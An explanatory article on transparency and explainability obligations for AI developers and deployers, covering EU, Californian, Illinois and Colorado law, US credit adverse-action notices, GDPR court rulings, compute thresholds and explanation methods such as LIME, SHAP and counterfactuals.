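# Transparency and explainability obligations for developers of advanced AI systems

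## What developers are asked to reveal, and to whom

Transparency and explainability obligations are rules and promises about what companies that build and use artificial intelligence must tell other people. A company may have to document how it made a system, publish part of that record, report accidents to a government, or give someone the reasons for a decision. The oldest of these duties predate modern AI. American lenders, for example, have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The duties of companies that make large AI models began mostly as promises in 2023, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since written many of them into law.

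### How a model reaches the people it affects

These models are general-purpose, so a single model can write code, summarise a contract and translate a letter. American laws call them foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes them as the base for many later applications and as expensive to produce because they need so much data and computing power. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models.

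A developer is the company that trains a model, which it does in two broad stages. In pre-training, it runs an enormous body of text through a neural network, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). Software compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, the developer addresses this by fine-tuning the model on a smaller set of chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and shifts the parameters towards those that scored well.

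Suppose a software firm builds a developer's model into a recruitment tool, and an employer buys the tool to sift job applications. The developer knows what data it used and what its tests found, but it has probably never heard of the applicants. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system someone else built. It knows who applied and what it did with the tool's rankings, but almost nothing about the training data. The software firm knows what settings and instructions it added, but none of the three has all of this information. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify making developers share information partly on the grounds that firms that build on a model need to understand it, both to make a working product and to meet their own legal duties.

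### Transparency, explainability, interpretability

Transparency means giving others information about how a model was made, tested and governed. Explainability is the ability to say, in terms a person can use, why a system produced a particular output. For example, a bank might explain a rejection by telling an applicant that her debts are too high for her income. Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings, like taking a gearbox apart to find out which gear slips.

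A developer can do well on transparency and badly on explainability. It could publish two hundred pages about a model and still not know why the model gave a particular customer a particular answer. An explanation is also faithful only if it gives the real reason for a decision. If a bank writes to an applicant that it refused her because of her debts, but its software actually marked her down for her postcode, the explanation is plausible but wrong.

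Official usage is less consistent than these definitions suggest. NIST, the US standards agency, used "interpretability" in its *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) to mean whether people can use an output to make a meaningful decision, which is closer to what most laws mean by an explanation. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework the agency is now revising, puts "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" under separate headings.

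### Four audiences

The documents that developers release to the public are the most heavily redacted. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is their policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may put all this in a system card, the document developers already tend to publish with a new model to describe its uses, limits and test results. They may redact trade secrets, or details that would endanger security, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed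 and why. In the EU, developers must also publish a summary of the sources and kinds of data they used for training.

Regulators can see much more. The AI Act, the EU's main statute on the subject, requires developers to have certain information ready if regulators ask. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* lists it: the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, how the developer obtained and selected its data, the computing power used, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of the most powerful models must also provide their evaluation strategies and results, and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Compared with EU regulators, California's regulator receives less documentation about the model and more about its dangers. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services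 summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a journalist cannot use that law to obtain them.

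The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out a separate list of what developers must tell companies that build on their models. Much of it repeats the regulator's list, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. It adds practical matters such as the maximum input size and how the model works with outside software. It leaves out computing power, energy use and the reasoning behind the design. SB 53 creates no separate document for these companies, but they can read the public report.

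The person affected by a decision has the narrowest claim to information. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based on certain high-risk systems, including many tools for hiring and credit scoring. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, not the developer. A rejected job applicant therefore asks the employer, which may have to ask the software firm that holds the developer's Annex XII documents. Those documents describe the model in general, and nothing Annex XII requires them to include would explain why her application ranked low.

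### What happens when a company breaks its word

The force of a disclosure duty depends on the kind of instrument behind it, and statutes carry penalties. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly outside audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each one after that (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

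An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. A company that ignores one faces a penalty only if an agency has used its powers under an existing statute to impose a requirement on that company. Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 addressed foundation models, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

A code of practice is a voluntary document that describes one accepted way to meet a legal duty. A developer can legally refuse to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models, but the European Commission then expects it to prove its compliance by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's point by point. The Commission also warns that such a company may receive more requests for information. A signatory that fails to follow the code loses a simple way to show compliance. Any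 fine would be for violating the underlying statute, and the Commission may reduce it for commitments the company did carry out.

Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no penalty of its own. Leading AI companies signed one such set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a company that ignores them mostly risks embarrassment. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites outside groups that grade companies on how well they have kept their commitments.

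Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework and chooses most of what goes into it, much as it would with a voluntary promise. But the state can fine the company for failing to follow the framework. The risk of a fine pushes the company to keep its commitments, and may also give its lawyers a reason to promise less.

### Counting operations

Nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists, so "the most capable models" is a poor legal definition. Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Commission favors this measure because it combines the model's size and the quantity of data into one number that a developer can estimate fairly easily, even before training starts. The Commission also concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

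For many language models the estimate takes one line:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so the full parameter count gives too high a figure. A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

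Take a dense model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

Now suppose that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add another 2 × 10^25. The total is 11 × 10^25, or 1.1 × 10^26.

Current law sets three important thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model. Above 10^23, the European Commission will usually treat a model that generates language as general-purpose. Above 10^25, EU law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and adds further duties. Above 10^26, California law classifies it as a frontier model. Pre-training the example model takes 9 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds both EU thresholds, so later training doesn't change its status in Europe. That total is 10% below California's threshold, but including post-training puts the model 10% above it.

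California's SB 53 classifies a model as a frontier model based on the computing power used to train it, including the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A model can therefore qualify because of training done after the original run. If its developer also takes in more than $500 million a year, the law's heaviest duties apply.

The Commission also counts post-training compute, and gives more detail about what else to include. If a developer uses a model to write 100 practice examples, keeps the best 10 for training and publishes none of them, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments does not count. When a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, which is called distillation, the compute used to train the parent is also excluded. That last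 exclusion looks like a gap, because a small model can gain much of a larger model's ability and stay under the threshold.

The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, within 30% of the true figure. SB 53 states no margin, and the example exceeds California's threshold by only 10%, so two competent engineers could disagree about whether the same model crosses it. Such cases may become more common. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), found that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training, which is the part of the total that determines whether this example crosses the threshold.

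### The main instruments by date

The AI Act dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the July 2026 amendments. The start dates for the Illinois law come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Date | Instrument | Kind | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US | Statute | Congress adds a duty to give reasons for refusing credit |
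| May 2018 | General Data Protection Regulation, EU | Statute | Starts to apply |
| July 2023 | White House AI commitments | Voluntary commitment | First seven companies sign |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, US | Executive order | President Biden signs |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary commitment | Leading AI companies sign |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act, EU | Statute | Enters into force |
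| 10 July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, EU | Code of practice | Commission publishes the code |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act, EU | Statute | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53, California | Statute | Governor Newsom signs |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act, New York | Statute | Governor Hochul signs |
| December 2025 | Order on a national AI policy framework, US | Executive order | President Trump signs |
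| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 and training-data law, California | Statutes | Take effect |
| 6 July 2026 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Statute | Governor Pritzker signs |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act, EU | Statute | Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2027 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Statute | Takes effect; framework and audit duties follow on 1 January 2028 |
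| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, EU | Statute | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply |

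## Explanations of automated decisions, from credit law to the AI Act

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned American lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Until then, a bank could refuse a woman a loan because she was married or single. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and required lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. That requirement has remained in force through several generations of scoring software.

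Lawyers call the resulting letter an adverse action notice. Adverse action also includes closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule implementing the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from a completed application to send the notice, which either states the reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The CFPB circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) traces the duty's purpose to a 1976 Senate report. The senators expected that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. They also thought applicants who knew the reason for a refusal could improve their finances or point out errors in the lender's information.

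### What counts as a reason

The notice must give the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that her score was too low. It has to name the factors that lowered the score, even if their connection to repayment is unclear. The official commentary on Regulation B gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

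With an old-fashioned scorecard, finding the principal reasons takes only subtraction. The lender awards points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 200:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, people who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
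|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 66 | 6 |
| Debt relative to income | 20 | 55 | 35 | 38 | 18 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 40 | 25 | 42 | 27 |
| Age of car | 30 | 37 | 7 | 33 | 3 |
| Total | 125 | 202 | 77 | 179 | 54 |

This applicant's debts counted most against her when she was compared with people who just passed, but her short time in the job counted most when she was compared with all applicants. The commentary allows either method. So even for a model simple enough to calculate by hand, the "main" reason depends partly on the choice of comparison. A sensible lender would list both factors. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but it states that more than four are unlikely to help.

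The subtraction works because each factor adds its own points regardless of the others. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on hundreds of others, so no input has a fixed number of points to subtract.

### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB's 2022 circular addressed lenders whose software was so complex that they could not accurately say why it had rejected an applicant. The bureau said that these lenders still had to give reasons, and that a lender may not use a complex model at all if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate ones. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. Some lenders use a second piece of software to estimate the reasons for a model's decision after the fact. The bureau did not forbid this, but it wrote in a footnote that lenders must be able to check the estimates, which may be impossible for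 the least interpretable models.

A second circular followed in September 2023. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal, and the bureau warned lenders against ticking the closest one instead of stating the actual factor. For instance, if an algorithm rejects someone because of her profession, the lender probably breaks the law by writing "insufficient projected income".

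The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn together, and the reason had little to do with credit models. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau's policy had become not to issue guidance, and its notice did not dispute the content of anything it withdrew. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* adds that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

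The statute and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons, because the circulars only interpreted that duty. An applicant can sue a lender that fails to give them. No official document now rejects the argument that a lender's model is too complicated to explain, but the regulation contains no exception for complicated models.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) describes three main changes. None of them alters adverse action notices, but one makes the notices less useful by removing the provisions on disparate impact, which is when a policy harms a protected group more than others without any intent to discriminate. An applicant might learn from her notice that a particular factor led to her denial, discover that it tracks race, and have a much weaker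 federal claim than before. The problem remains, and in November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### Did the GDPR create a right to explanation?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more than credit, but it is less clear about what reasons people are owed. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

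Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, a company must volunteer certain facts when it obtains someone's data, and under Article 15 that person can ask for them later. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, all three articles require the company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", plus the significance and expected consequences for the person. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Recitals are the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, which help courts interpret it but cannot create duties by themselves.

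Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in a 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, that the GDPR gave people a right to be informed about how a system works in general, but no right to the reasons for a particular decision. A company has to provide the Article 13 information when it collects the data, before any decision exists, so that information can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words, so they argued that it must mean the same thing, even for someone who asks after a decision. The drafting history also supported their reading, since Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text and the final compromise left it in the recital.

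Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They thought the word "meaningful" had to add something to the requirement, and read it as meaningful to the person concerned. Information is useful to her if it helps her exercise her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation are so distinct. Someone who knows how a system turns inputs into outputs, and knows her own inputs, can work out why she got her result.

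That last argument is strong for the scorecard above but weak for a large neural network, because nobody can trace by hand how the network gets from inputs to output. The argument from purpose doesn't have this weakness, and the EU's highest court later found it persuasive.

### Two credit scores in Luxembourg

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The company disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which data it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

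If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ much of an explanation, because the lender that made the decision did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, said it had decided nothing. In December 2023 the Court of Justice (case C-634/21) ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges read "decision" broadly, partly because a narrow reading would let companies escape Article 22 by splitting the work between them. They also relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal of almost all consumer loans.

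This shifts the duty to the company that understands the calculation. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that scores job applicants for employers who mostly follow its scores. It applies less readily to a developer that only supplies a model, because the GDPR places these duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A developer whose customer runs the model on the customer's own applicants is usually not the controller.

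The next case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK "meaningful information about the logic involved". The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK challenged the city's decision, and the Viennese court asked the EU Court of Justice what the phrase required.

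In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation (case C-203/22). The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The judges reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision they do not understand, much as Selbst and Powles had argued eight years earlier. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough.

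The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. A credit firm might write, for example, that she would have passed with two more years at her current address. This is more useful to her than an American notice, which could give only "length of residence" as the reason. But the American lender must send its notice whether a human or a machine made the decision. The European right covers only decisions a machine makes alone, a category that SCHUFA broadened, and the person often has to ask for an explanation.

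The Court held that if a company believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides by weighing the interests in that case. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

A company can follow this judgment and still fail to help a person understand the decision if its account of the model is wrong. SmarterArticles cites a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction".

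In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The draft replaces the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. A decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make it easier for a bank to automate its lending completely. The draft keeps the Article 15 wording on meaningful information, but lets companies refuse abusive access requests, which people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree before such a proposal becomes law. The AI Act amendments of July 2026 came from a separate bill and did not change Article 22.

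### The AI Act's two articles

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a human genuinely weighs a computer's recommendation before deciding. The AI Act covers many of these decisions. Under its Article 86, the deployer owes an explanation of a decision it makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so the right still applies when a manager reads the system's ranking and makes the final choice. The right covers hiring, credit scoring and other uses such as public benefits and exam grading. The person affected must consider the decision harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR still mainly governs a fully automated loan refusal.

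A deployer can explain only what it understands, so Article 13 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions. The provider is the company that puts the finished system on the market. For a recruitment tool built on a language model, that is normally the software firm, not the model's developer. The instructions must cover the tool's purpose, accuracy and known risks, its performance for particular groups where appropriate, and the human oversight it needs. They must also describe any technical features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable". A provider could argue that it has nothing to describe because its system has no such features. The regulator would then have to reply that deployers cannot interpret the system's output at all, so the system fails the general transparency requirement.

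The duty affects the model's developer indirectly, through the provider of the high-risk system. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The provider could negotiate for help with explaining individual outputs, which would go beyond the standard documents that developers must give firms building on their models. A small provider may not be able to get such a clause from a very large developer.

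Article 86 has little to apply to until the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring take effect, and the July 2026 amendments postponed those rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act also leaves out many systems already on the market by the starting date, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Until the high-risk rules apply, an applicant whose rejection involved real human judgement has no right to an explanation under either EU law. South Korea's duty to explain the results of high-impact AI, by contrast, has applied since January 2026.

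### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law drops the requirements for risk assessment programmes and impact assessments, and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It relies mostly on disclosure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the deadline (*A view from DC*, 2026). California's rules on automated decisions under its privacy act start the same day, but only for businesses the act covers.

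The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with exemptions for many insurers and health-care organisations. It applies when a system's output was more than a trivial factor in the decision and affected the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. If the outcome is bad for the person, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. That person can then ask for the names of the system and its developer, and for the kinds and sources of data the system used. They can also correct factual errors and request a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

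The statute does not require this notice to include the principal reasons for the decision. The attorney general's office added that requirement in draft rules published in August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The draft rules borrow heavily from credit law, including the ban on citing "internal standards or policies", but require more than credit law does. If a landlord's software gives a tenant a property-damage risk score of 82 out of 100, the landlord must disclose the score and the data behind it. An employer that rejects someone because software inferred her socioeconomic status must identify that inference and say that it came from her job history and location.

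Business groups opposed the rules through the autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions of the October draft went beyond the statute, and asked for at least a year to comply. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this offer was not binding. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules. The department had adopted a final version by 2 December. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), it expressly covers both activities and specifies when a company may refuse a human review. A bank that sends a card debt to collectors because of a software prediction may therefore have to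 notify the customer under Colorado law even when federal credit law requires no notice.

Colorado's statute is unusually explicit about developers' duties. A developer must give deployers the information they reasonably need to write their notices, as well as the system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. It may withhold trade secrets but must tell the deployer that it is doing so. Under the August draft, a company that builds an application on someone else's language model and sells it for decisions of this kind would have to obtain the model developer's documents as far as possible and pass them on.

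The draft put the most pressure on developers through a rule about deployers. A deployer would break the law if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons behind the software's influence. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, told employers that they cannot use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if its vendor cannot produce the reasons for an individual output. The CFPB had reached the same position in 2022 without regulating software vendors. Such rules give developers a commercial reason to make their products explainable, or at least appear explainable, because customers cannot lawfully use products they can't explain.

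Enforcement is mild by comparison. Only Colorado's attorney general can bring a case under the new law, which gives rejected applicants no new right to sue. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing a case.

### An ordinary chatbot answer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she could get a mortgage, and it tells her she has no chance. She may give up on buying a house, but none of these laws entitles her to reasons. American credit law does not help because she has not applied to a lender. Under the GDPR she can ask the developer for her personal data, but the right to an explanation depends on a decision with significant effects, and a discouraging answer is hard to describe as one. A general chatbot answering a question is not a high-risk system under the AI Act. Colorado's statute excludes software that converses with consumers, provided that nobody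 markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids such use.

Duties to explain apply when someone uses a chatbot to make a decision about another person. A bank that lets a language model choose its borrowers must give applicants the same specific reasons as a bank that uses a scorecard. In Europe, an employer that follows a chatbot's ranking of job applicants without real human judgement already comes under Article 22 of the GDPR and has to explain the ranking. After December 2027, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool may also count as the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties that a software vendor would otherwise have.

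If a Colorado landlord pastes forty rental applications into a general-purpose chatbot, asks it to rank them and rejects the bottom thirty, he owes each rejected applicant a notice. The exclusion for conversational software does not protect him, because he intended to use the output for a housing decision. But the chatbot's developer owes him no documentation, because it never marketed or licensed the product for choosing tenants. If he asks the chatbot why it ranked an applicant thirty-fourth, it will write a fluent explanation citing her income and rental history, but he has no way of knowing whether those were the reasons.

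## How far a model's output can be explained

The landlord's chatbot ranked his applicants through billions of multiplications that nobody can follow. Lenders had a milder version of this problem years ago, when they moved from scorecards to models too complex to explain by subtraction. Many researchers responded by changing a model's inputs and observing how its outputs changed, without examining its internal workings. This work produced two ways of giving the reasons that credit law and the GDPR call for. Feature attribution divides responsibility for a decision among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision.

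### Attribution with LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced an attribution method called LIME. A complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one applicant, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres, and LIME exploits this. To explain a refusal, the software makes thousands of altered copies of the application, runs each one through the lender's model and records the scores. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, counting the copies that most resemble the original most heavily. The best formula is the one that minimises:

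**sum over all copies of [closeness × (model's score − formula's score)²] + penalty for complexity**

The weights in that formula are the explanation. LIME needs no access to the model's parameters, so it works on any model that someone can query.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on software that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The software got 94% of its test posts right, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

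If the model's behaviour changes sharply even close to the applicant, no simple formula will fit it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user. The software also picks the altered copies at random, so a lender that runs LIME twice for the same applicant may get somewhat different reasons. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

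SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a year later, borrows a formula that game theorists use to divide a payout among players who earned it together. The software starts from the average score, reveals the applicant's details one at a time and notes how the expected score moves. The result can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every order:

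**contribution of an input = average over all orders of (expected score after revealing it − expected score before)**

The contributions add up exactly to the gap between the applicant's score and the average. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way to divide the gap that also satisfies two other conditions: a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because thirty inputs form over a billion combinations, so most software estimates the contributions from a sample.

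### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation, but they still thought people should get one. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), they and Chris Russell proposed a kind that reveals almost nothing about how the model works. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000.

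To find such a statement, software searches for an altered application that reaches the target score while staying as close as possible to the real one. It minimises:

**λ × (altered application's score − target score)² + distance from the real application**

The software raises λ, the weight on reaching the target, until the altered application's score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues measured distance by dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread across the population, then adding up the results. Using this measure tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

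Wachter and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on a small neural network, with 941 weights, that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a cruder measure of the distance between the original and altered records, one student's counterfactual required a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops near 4. The better measure produced sensible exam scores, but the counterfactuals for Black students also changed their race to white, which showed that the network was using race in its predictions. The researchers warned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

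### One refusal, two kinds of advice

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 1.5 on this formula:

**score = 0.5 × income in tens of thousands − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.3 × years employed**

When a model scores applicants with a weighted sum of inputs that vary independently, each input's SHAP contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value for that input.

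| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Years employed | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | −0.6 |
| **Score** | | **1.0** | **3.3** | **−2.3** |

Suppose a lender refuses a loan applicant whose score is 0.5 short of approval. Attribution identifies missed payments as the main reason, while a counterfactual explanation shows that another 10,000 of income would make up the shortfall. Both explanations are true, but they suggest different remedies. They differ because attribution compares her with the average applicant, who passes easily, and the counterfactual compares her with someone who barely passes. If the refusal letter mentions only missed payments, she may wait for them to drop off her record without knowing that a modest raise would get her the loan.

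The counterfactual isn't unique either, since two more years in her job would lift her score to 1.6. Which option the software reports depends on how much applicants differ from one another. If incomes typically vary by 15,000 and time in a job by two years, the extra income is the smaller change (0.67 of the usual spread, against 0.83 for the 1.67 years she needs). If incomes vary by only 10,000, the software reports the extra time in her job instead. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that neither calculation accounts for what is easy for her. The most useful counterfactual is the one that is easiest for the applicant, and a lender would have to ask her which one that is.

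Attribution also becomes less clear when inputs interact. If the lender deducts a further point from applicants who have both more than one missed payment and less than three years in their job, her score drops to 0. When her values replace the average applicant's one at a time, the extra deduction appears with whichever of these two inputs is entered second. SHAP averages over the two orders and assigns half a point to each input, so missed payments now account for −1.7 and employment for −1.1. This is a fair way to divide the deduction, but it is a convention, and neither input alone would have lowered her score by that extra half point.

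### When convincing explanations turned out wrong

By 2018 researchers had many attribution methods but few ways to tell whether any of them was right. This was a particular problem for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. People had tended to judge the maps by whether they looked reasonable.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that a faithful method should pass. In one, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. The maps should have changed drastically in both cases. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomised,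 while those from plain gradients and GradCAM changed. The maps that stayed the same closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and learns nothing from data, so a map of a bird can persuade people just because it shows the bird's outline.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that whether a method passes the sanity checks depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images built so that only one of several objects determined the label. A pass or failure on one task therefore doesn't establish how a method will perform on others.

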